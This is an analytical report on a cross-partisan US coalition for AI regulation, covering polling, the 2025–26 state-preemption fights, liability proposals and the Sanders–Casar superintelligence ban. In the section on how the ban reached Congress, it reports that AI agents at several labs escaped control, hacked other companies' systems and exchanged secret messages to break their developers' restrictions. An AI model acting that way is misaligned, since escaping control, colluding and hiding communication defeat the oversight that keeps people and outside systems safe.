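Testing powerful models before release has wider support. Hawley and Blumenthal have a bill for it, the conservatives of Humans First asked Trump for it, and Sanders and the unions seem unlikely to oppose it. The Declaration goes further and would let independent reviewers forbid some systems before anyone develops them, but it doesn't say who the reviewers would work for.

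The allies have proposed at least four ways for the federal government to oversee AI. Sanders and Casar want a new department. Hawley and Blumenthal would use the Department of Energy, which already employs nuclear weapons scientists and owns some of the world's largest computers. Tegmark wants an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, and Bannon wants the president to act. Many conservatives dislike creating federal agencies, so using an existing department would probably win more Republican votes.

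The allies may find it harder to agree on what "independent" means. The Declaration contrasts independent oversight with self-regulation by industry, and all the allies can accept independence in that sense. Progressives and unions would presumably also want a regulator that Trump could not direct. Since 2025 Trump has dismissed members of several commissions that Congress had designed to be independent of the White House, including Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission. Trump's supporters may see nothing wrong with the dismissals, on the grounds that voters have no way to remove officials the president cannot fire.

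The allies could avoid much of this argument with a bill that requires tests and publishes the results but gives no one the power to block a model. Such a bill might well pass, but companies could still lawfully release systems that had failed, and preventing that is what makes testing valuable to FLI.

### Lawsuits and prison

Liability is the demand most likely to succeed. Courts would enforce it, so Congress would not have to create or trust a new regulator. In September 2025 Hawley and Dick Durbin, then the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, introduced a bill that would let people sue AI developers under product liability law, much as they can sue the maker of a defective car. Parents, unions and consumer groups have good reasons to support such a law, and senators can back it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

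The details of liability are harder to agree on. The Declaration would hold "developers and deployers" liable, with time limits on lawsuits that allow for slow-emerging harm. A deployer may be a school district, a hospital or a church that offers its members a chatbot. Some of the allies run such institutions or represent people who work in them, and they may want to protect these institutions from the kind of lawsuit they would welcome against OpenAI. Many Republicans have also spent their careers trying to limit what plaintiffs can win in court. The Project Liberty Institute signed with reservations about liability.

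Criminal penalties for executives are popular, but the law would have to specify exactly which systems are illegal before prosecutors could enforce it. Congress could define a banned companion app for children fairly precisely. For "catastrophic harm," it would need to set a threshold, such as a number of deaths, and specify what an executive must have known.

Bargaining could divide the allies even where they agree on the aim. Congress often passes contested measures by tying them to popular ones, and child safety is the obvious popular part of any AI package. Garcia told Curi that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a long-delayed bill on social media. "We don't trade lives," she said. FLI has reason to welcome her refusal, because it would lose its most persuasive witnesses for a broader bill if parents settled for a law that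 protected only children.

### Limits on what chatbots may say

Several of the principles restrict speech, or something much like it. The allies want labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work. They want chatbots to identify themselves as artificial and not to claim experiences they lack, and they oppose "sycophantic validation", meaning flattery that keeps people using the product. But they also say that AI must not curtail freedom of speech.

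The Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against deceptive business practices, could enforce a simple rule that a chatbot must say it is a machine. Politicians in both parties, Hollywood unions and pastors could all support that. A rule against flattery would be much harder to write, because an official would have to decide when encouragement becomes manipulation. A conservative who fears government censorship might not want a Democratic administration making that decision about a Christian counseling app, and a progressive might not want a Republican administration making it about an app for gay teenagers.

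Labeling rules have already caused a dispute of this kind. In 2024 California passed a law against deceptive AI content about elections that also required labels on parody. A video maker who had mocked Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law on free speech grounds. Many conservatives took the video maker's side.

The courts have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat it as protected speech at that early stage, and the parties later agreed to settle. According to Richardson, in *Keep the Future Human*, FLI's guests in New Orleans worried that giving chatbots speech protections blurs the line between persons and machines. Civil liberties lawyers may reply that the relevant rights belong to the company that writes the software and the adult who wants to use it, rather than to the chatbot.

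### Sharing the wealth

"Shared Prosperity" is one of the easiest principles to sign because it commits signers only to the idea that the benefits of AI should be shared "broadly". Sanders has given it a specific meaning. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* describes his plan for a public investment fund, funded by a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the top AI companies. The fund could send every American a check for $1,000. The public would also get half the representation at every major AI company, and its representatives could block decisions they considered harmful.

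Hardly any Republican in Congress would vote for the government to own half of OpenAI. Some of FLI's other allies might hesitate too, because the government would then profit whenever OpenAI grew. It could become as reluctant to slow the company down as any other shareholder, although Sanders expects the public's representatives to do the opposite. A populist conservative who wants to help workers might prefer tariffs, limits on immigration or a ban on replacing certain jobs. All of these people can sincerely say they favor shared prosperity.

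### What voters told FLI's pollsters

FLI says that voters are more united than politicians. It commissioned a poll to accompany each of its two main statements. The poll for the Statement on Superintelligence surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025. Harrison Dupré reports in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that 64 percent thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. About 73 percent supported robust regulation of AI, and only 5 percent favored rapid, unregulated development.

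Aguirre has made stronger claims than these numbers support. Richardson reports that Aguirre opened the New Orleans meeting by telling the guests that 95 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. If he got that figure by subtracting the 5 percent from 100, he counted everyone who was undecided or wanted something in between as a supporter of regulation. In the poll, 73 percent wanted robust regulation.

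FLI tested the Declaration's principles in a second poll, an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19 and 20, 2026. Respondents first chose between two visions of AI. In the first, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies are accountable. In the second, AI advances fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. About 80 percent chose the first and 10 percent the second.

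Large majorities of both Harris and Trump voters from 2024 took FLI's side of this question. Among Harris voters, 89 percent chose the first vision, compared with 73 percent of Trump voters, 14 percent of whom preferred the second. FLI describes Harris voters' support for oversight as "slightly stronger", but 16 points is a considerable gap.

On superintelligence, 69 percent agreed that its development "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" on safety, as well as strong public support. Another 9 percent disagreed, and 22 percent took neither side. Support had been 64 percent the previous fall, but FLI had since changed both the wording and the people it asked, so the increase is weak evidence that opinion changed.

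The poll is also less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, 1,004 people, which would have a margin of error of about 3 points. The Future of Life Institute's margin is 4.7 points because it weighted the answers to match the electorate and, as a sensible precaution, by how well people did on attention checks, which included questions about politicians who do not exist. The poll is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 435 people, and the margin for Trump or Harris voters alone is probably near 7 points. The gap between the two groups and the overall majority are both too big to be chance.

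### How the wording changes the answer

FLI asked people to choose between two visions, which combmixes many questions into one. A voter might want strict protection for children and strong privacy rights, but otherwise prefer to leave AI companies alone. The first vision offers her both, along with regulation she doesn't want. The second offers light regulation but includes nothing on children or privacy. She will probably choose the first. Of every 100 people, 80 chose the first vision. If 25 of those 80 think as she does, only 55 want the broader regulation that FLI infers from the result.

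Those 25 are invented for illustration, but independent surveys show differences of about this size. In an August 2024 survey published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. It did not list attractive benefits for either side. About 58 percent worried more that the government would not go far enough, and 21 percent that it would go too far.

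In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent preferred to keep the rules, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans. Support was higher, at 97 percent, when Gallup asked the same people only whether AI safety and security should be subject to rules, without mentioning a trade-off.

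| Survey | People asked | Choice offered | Stricter side | Looser side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLI, fall 2025 | 2,000 adults | Robust regulation, or fast development without it | 73% | 5% |
| FLI, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | AI that serves people, with many protections, or fast progress without heavy rules | 80% | 10% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults | Keep safety rules even if AI slows, or speed up even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
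| Pew, August 2024 | 5,410 adults | Worry that regulation will not go far enough, or that it will go too far | 58% | 21% |

The surveys differ in date, method and wording, so the effect of any one phrase cannot be isolated from the table. But the table does show that FLI did not invent the majority. Gallup had no stake in the Declaration and got the same 80 percent with a question that included a real tradeoff. Pew's 58 percent is a better measure of how many people want more regulation than they expect to get.

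The support FLI found for banning superintelligence, which Pew and Gallup did not ask about, is more fragile. Most people have never had to think about the subject, and a cautious condition such as "until it is safe" is easy to agree with. None of the results FLI highlighted came from a question that mentioned China. Gallup found that about four in five Americans thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many voters must therefore want both safety rules and a lead in AI, which is the conflict that Sanders and Bannon failed to resolve. A better poll question would be whether Congress should forbid American companies to build superintelligence even if Chinese companies continued. I would expect support to be well below 69 percent.

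Pew also found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But 54 percent of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. The gap probably has a lot to do with who was president, and it might reverse under a Democrat. This is awkward for the alliance, because the voters most eager for regulation may distrust the government that would have to carry it out.

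### From agreement to votes

Popular proposals often lose when people vote on them. For years, more than four in five Americans have told pollsters that they support background checks on all gun buyers. Yet a 2016 Maine referendum on requiring checks for most private sales lost by about 52 to 48. By then, voters had heard months of argument about the details, and opponents were more motivated than supporters. AI companies and their investors could pay for a similar campaign against any serious restriction on their work.

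In most elections, voters choose between candidates who disagree about taxes, abortion and immigration as well as AI. Of every hundred Trump voters, 73 preferred FLI's vision, but if only one in twenty of those 73 would change sides over AI, a Democrat who supported that vision would gain fewer than four votes. That could decide a close Senate race but not a race in a safe district, where a legislator has more to fear from a primary opponent funded by the AI industry.

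FLI's allies hope to make AI matter more in elections. Curi reported that some speakers at the assembly wanted to use concerns about jobs, energy costs and children to sway undecided voters. These issues may win elections for people who favor regulation, but a candidate who wins by promising cheaper electricity and safer chatbots has no mandate to ban superintelligence.

Questions that make voters choose would provide better evidence of their views. Pollsters could describe pairs of candidates whose positions on AI, taxes and abortion vary at random, and measure how much the AI position affects which candidate people pick. They could also ask people to name the country's most important problem without suggesting any answers, as Gallup does regularly. Politicians would have more reason to worry about AI if large numbers of people named it unprompted than if they only endorsed a list of agreeable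 principles.

### What real agreement would look like in Congress

Joint bills are better evidence of agreement than joint appearances, because sponsors must settle on definitions, penalties and who will enforce the law. By that standard, Hawley agrees with Blumenthal on testing and companion chatbots, and with Durbin on liability. But they cover narrower subjects than the Declaration, and agreement among a few senators does not show that a majority would vote for the bills.

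In September 2026, the AI safety bill with the best chance of passing came from outside FLI's alliance. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was working on it with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Senate Majority Leader John Thune. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cites sources who considered it the only one that could pass before 2027. Thune, unlike Bannon or Sanders, can decide what the Senate votes on. Ordinary bargaining between party leaders may therefore produce a law sooner than a cross-partisan alliance does, though the alliance may have made those leaders more willing to bargain.

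Votes that carried a political risk would be more convincing still, such as a Republican's vote for mandatory approval of new models against Trump's wishes, or a California Democrat's vote for a ban that local employers opposed. Outside Congress, unions could spend money on an AI safety bill that contained nothing for workers, or Bannon could campaign against a Republican who had blocked such a bill. The hardest test would be a recorded vote on Sanders and Casar's ban, because Republicans who admire Bannon would then have to choose between the statement he signed and the president he supports.

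## The fight over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026

On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year bar on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides or blocks state law, have since tried several other ways to achieve it. The fight is a good test of what FLI adds to an alliance between left and right, because most of the letters, votes and advertisements are public.

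### A ten-year bar with nothing in its place

House Republicans surprised the technology industry and outraged state governments in May 2025 by adding a ban on enforcing state AI laws to the budget bill, Fortune (2025) reported. For a decade, it would have stopped states and localities from enforcing almost any law on AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", including laws already in force. The last category includes software that screens job applicants or helps landlords set rents. More than 140 organizations objected in a May 19 letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (National Consumer Law Center, 2025). They said a company could deliberately design a harmful algorithm and remain "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public".

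Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the ban on state AI laws in 2024, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025). It was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

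Supporters of the clause said that Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce and that a patchwork of state laws would hurt startups and help China. AI products cross state lines, and a company that faces fifty sets of rules may follow the strictest, which lets California or New York regulate the whole country. These are good reasons to have one national rule, but the clause would have removed the states' rules without providing a national one. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, pointed out that states had passed laws on children's safety and copyright in AI, while Congress had failed to do so.

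### How the Senate came to vote

The House narrowly passed the budget bill on May 22. Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that don't directly affect spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state AI laws would have violated it. Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money for AI and broadband.

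This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Opponents warned that a state with AI laws might lose its share of a $42 billion program to extend internet access, as well as its share of the $500 million the bill added for AI. Republicans who had no particular objection to AI companies now had to consider voters who were waiting for internet access.

The rewritten clause survived the Byrd Rule, so opponents needed votes to remove it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explained that four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat voted for removal. Blackburn, Rand Paul and Josh Hawley had reportedly signed a letter asking the majority leader to take the clause out, and two more Republicans had expressed concerns.

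On June 29, Cruz tried to win Blackburn over. They agreed to shorten the proposed bar on state AI laws to five years and to exempt child safety laws and other "generally applicable" ones, but only if those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The next day, more than 130 organizations attacked the deal in a letter posted by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). They argued that the exemption was nearly worthless because many of these laws were written for AI and burdened it by design. Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices and likenesses.

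Blackburn, of Tennessee, backed out that day, saying the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators and conservatives". She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell and others in an amendment to delete it. The Senate approved the amendment at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

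### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, said the vote did not reflect senators' real positions. In his account, Blackburn's reversal had thrown Republicans into chaos, and their leaders wanted to reunite them before the final vote on the budget bill. The leaders aimed for 100 to 0, he said, partly so that everyone would see the tally was artificial. He called the outcome "a really close win for opponents of the moratorium". *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary by an opponent of the moratorium, quotes Chilson and accepts his explanation.

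Chilson supports preemption, so he had a motive to make the defeat look narrow. But his account fits the rest of the evidence. The whole budget bill passed 51 to 50 later that day, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*), so Republican leaders could not risk a quarrel over AI. Once the provision was certain to lose, no senator gained anything by defending it. If senators had voted according to their actual views, the result would probably have been within a few votes of a tie.

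The senators in the majority also wanted different things. Cantwell hoped the vote would clear the way for a federal framework. Some Republicans were protecting their own states' laws or broadband grants, and others were defending states' rights in general. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* notes that catastrophic risk, which FLI exists to reduce, hardly came up in the debate. One exception was Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, who said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The vote is evidence that both parties distrust large technology companies, but not that they fear superintelligence.

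### Who defeated it

State officials were probably the most important opponents, because senators of both parties have to work with them. In a letter, 260 state legislators, Republicans and Democrats from all 50 states, complained that Congress had done little for years about privacy or social media. They asked for "the enactment, rather than the erasure, of thoughtful AI policy solutions" (*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*). Inside Privacy also counts 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, organized the governors.

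The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to urge viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty", and he told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral. Trump never said anything specific in public about the bar on state AI laws, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). That left Republican senators free to oppose it without defying him. The Heritage Foundation also opposed the bar.

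Nonprofits supplied most of the organized pressure. The progressive group Demand Progress ran the May letter. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, led the June 30 letter with Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which Brad Carson runs. Carson's group also collected 25,000 petitions in two weeks. Parents whose children had died after harm online appealed to senators. One parent, Megan Garcia, said the bar would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The American Federation of Musicians signed the May letter, and the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists signed the June letter.

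FLI's part was much smaller. Its own account, *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025), lists a video advertisement and some interviews. Jason Van Beek, for instance, told The Washington Post that a Washington nail salon would have more rules to follow than an AI company under the ban. FLI has not disclosed the advertisement's cost or any meetings with senators about the ban. It signed the June 30 letter but not the Demand Progress letter in May.

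Groups other than FLI produced the best-known polling. Common Sense Media commissioned one survey, and the Institute for Family Studies found that 55 percent of 2024 voters opposed the moratorium on state AI laws and 18 percent supported it (*Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin*).

### Would it have failed without FLI?

The result would almost certainly have been the same without FLI. The decision depended on a few Republican senators, especially Blackburn, who cited concern for children, artists and conservatives. The people with the most influence on those subjects were governors, Nashville musicians, bereaved parents and right-wing broadcasters. The longer accounts by Axios and the Associated Press explain the result without mentioning FLI.

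If the vote was as close as Chilson says, a small push might have changed it, and the June 30 letter made the argument about Tennessee the same day Blackburn backed out. The letter is FLI's closest publicly documented link to the decision. But FLI was one of more than 130 signatories and did not lead the effort, and the letter would have read the same without FLI. FLI may have done more in private. If some of its 2025 grants went to the groups that led the fight, it also deserves part of the credit for their work. Someone would have to trace the individual grants to find out.

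The dates weaken any large claim about FLI's role even more. FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence almost four months after the vote and held the New Orleans meeting three months after that. By then Bannon, Garcia, the American Federation of Teachers and the Institute for Family Studies had all opposed the bar. So had Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, in the same letter as Encode, although Gebru had rejected FLI's pause letter two years before. Left and right had therefore already aligned on AI. FLI did not create this opposition, but it did useful work by recruiting from it and giving it a more ambitious demand.

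### The second attempt and the executive order

The push for preemption resumed within five months. On November 18, 2025, Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and called for "one Federal Standard", according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Republicans in Congress, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, wanted to put preemption in the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes. Attorneys general objected again, and Demand Progress sent a longer letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The performers' union SAG-AFTRA signed this time, but FLI again did not.

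FLI did more under its own name. It gave readers a form for contacting their representatives, and Michael Kleinman called an exemption for AI companies "corporate welfare" in a TIME article. *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), which FLI sent to more than 65,000 subscribers, said that Americans of both parties rejected preemption "by a 3-to-1 margin".

That figure matches the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, which found 57 percent against and 19 percent in favor. The question was about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill", so some people may have objected to the use of that bill. On November 26, the same pollster, YouGov, asked 14,928 adults more plainly whether they supported the federal government "blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" (YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states from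 passing* (2025)). The five answers drew 14, 20, 17, 19 and 30 percent. If these follow YouGov's usual order, from strong support to strong opposition and then "not sure", the public may have been almost evenly split, with 34 percent in favor, 36 percent against and 30 percent undecided.

Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, and on December 11 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. The order makes state AI laws expensive to keep. It directs the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them in court, and it makes states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out within days that a president cannot repeal a state law, and he has opposed each later step (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President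 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

Colorado's 2024 AI Act was among the broadest in the country. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but they were probably not the only reason, because Colorado's legislators had amended the act before.

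The administration kept trying to preempt state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. The right remained divided over preemption. In January, free-market organizations including Chilson's had urged Congress in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) to adopt temporary preemption, the policy Bannon and many Republican governors had helped to defeat.

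### The Great American AI Act

Preemption returned to Congress in a more attractive form on June 4, 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but leave in place state laws on how people use them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would displace California's rule that developers summarize their training data, as well as the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois.

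In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The plans would have to cover models that a company uses only internally, including the danger that such a model evades human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

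| Proposal | State laws it would override | What it offers in return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House budget clause, May 2025 | Almost all laws on AI and automated decisions, for ten years | Nothing |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | The same with some exemptions, for five years, in states that took the money | A share of $500 million |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Safety plans and fines for the largest developers |
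| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers covering risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Safety plans, outside review and enforcement powers |

After the vote itself, the opponents' most important achievement was changing what Congress was offering. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* had predicted in late 2025 that any new bar on state AI laws would need substantive federal policy attached to have a realistic chance. The change brought loss of control, which hardly anyone had raised in the 2025 debate, into a bill with sponsors from both parties. FLI can take only a small share of the credit, for the reasons given earlier.

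The draft was also close to the bargain that Anton Leicht had expected to split the alliance, which traded state laws for narrow safety rules. Two of the main AI safety groups rejected it. Carson called the loss of state laws a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states. Their refusal is better evidence of solidarity than a joint statement, because these groups gave up something they wanted. But the sacrifice was modest, since the draft required companies to publish plans without giving anyone the power to block a dangerous model. A stronger offer might still divide them.

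More than 200 state legislators from 42 states then wrote to Congress against the preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the letter. They warned that a ban on regulating "development" could override laws against training AI on images of child abuse or on copyrighted work, and that companies would use it in court to challenge laws that Congress had not meant to affect. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* credits Americans for Responsible Innovation and five other groups, including Public Citizen and Encode but not FLI, with gathering thousands of petitions in Massachusetts.

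On July 23 the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which explicitly preserves state protections for minors, general consumer law and rules for businesses that use AI. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

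### Where matters stood in December 2026

No federal statute overrides state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action since. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of the House. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" for the next version, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Her proposal is close to the "floor, not a ceiling" that FLI and the unions requested in their letter on workers that spring. Companies have little reason to support it, because it would leave in place many of the differences between state laws that they have spent two years trying to escape.

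FLI's allies have so far had the easier task, which is blocking federal limits on state AI laws. In July 2025 they needed 51 Senate votes, and objections about broadband, country singers and the Constitution all helped. The organizations that signed the May 2025 letter told Congress that they would "undoubtedly disagree with each other" about other parts of the bill. To pass a federal minimum standard, they would have to agree on its contents and on who decides whether a state's law is more protective. They would then have to get it through both houses and past Trump, and AI companies could block it at any of those points.

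## Congress and the midterm elections in 2026

Two progressives in Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, fourteen months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to leave state AI laws in place. The bill proposes a federal ban on superintelligence, which is FLI's main demand. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. FLI had published its Statement on Superintelligence less than eleven months earlier, and Tegmark had spoken at Sanders's event on Capitol Hill that spring, so FLI clearly has a claim to some of the credit. But many other events in 2026 would have alarmed Congress without any campaign.

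### How the ban reached Congress

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech on February 25, Sanders (2026) described the start of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". A month later, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, proposed to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) describes their bill as the first of its kind. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) opens with the finding that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences". The warnings it relies on appear to include FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. If so, the bill is unusually direct evidence that FLI's campaign reached the people who write bills.

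OpenAI traced a July intrusion at Hugging Face to its own testing, and by September Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, adds that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It quotes one message as "We should obey collective." The message proves little, because a model trained on science fiction can easily produce a sentence like that. It is more worrying that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

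Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer his 16 questions about Hugging Face. Sanders and Casar used the incidents as their main argument for a ban. They pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all promised to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and said none had taken meaningful steps to keep the promise. Their announcement does not mention FLI.

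The warnings from Anthropic's researchers came the following week, too late to have inspired the bill, but they had a large effect on the rest of Congress. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". LaCasse reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the talks among Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune about a more modest safety bill. OpenAI also lobbied, urging congressional offices on September 9 to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described the company as the strongest supporter of the bipartisan Senate talks, a role that usually brings some say over what a law contains.

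*Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) first reported that Sanders had invited senators from both parties to a closed briefing on the dangers of AI. The briefing took place on September 16, the day after FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Tegmark, FLI's chair, therefore had direct access to senators when they were especially anxious about AI. Because the session was closed, outsiders cannot tell whether he persuaded anyone whom Hinton or Cotra would not have.

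Sanders and Casar released the text of their bill on September 23. Sanders evidently meant it partly for the midterm campaign, since he said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that "an existential catastrophe for humanity" was the most likely result of the current path.

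### What the Act would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which the sponsors' summary defines in two ways. A system qualifies if its abilities match or exceed those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government.

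The Act is stricter than FLI's statement in two ways. FLI wants to prohibit AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, while the Act would prohibit AI that matches them at a broad range of tasks, as some current models arguably do. FLI would also lift its ban once scientists and the public agreed, whereas the Act's ban would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it.

The Act would also ban systems that show early signs of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the Act defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act lists six such traits, and any one of them makes a system illegal. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.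 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Such a list is sensible because a law that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. For the same reason, the Act would forbid people to possess or fund a banned system and forbid companies to use one even internally. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin inside a company, months before any product reached the public.

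Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, a company would submit a plan to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing the system. The department would also monitor the strongest models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of experts would advise the department.

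The pause has no fixed length and could easily last for years. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of the 2002 law that created it, but it mostly combined existing agencies. An AI department would have to hire scarce specialists away from the companies it regulated, and write rules on questions those specialists have not settled.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders's office calls the "corporate death penalty", presumably meaning that the government would dissolve them. The office compares these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The United States would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence and use export controls to prevent it abroad. Casar admitted that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause before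 any such agreement exists.

### Would it outlaw today's AI?

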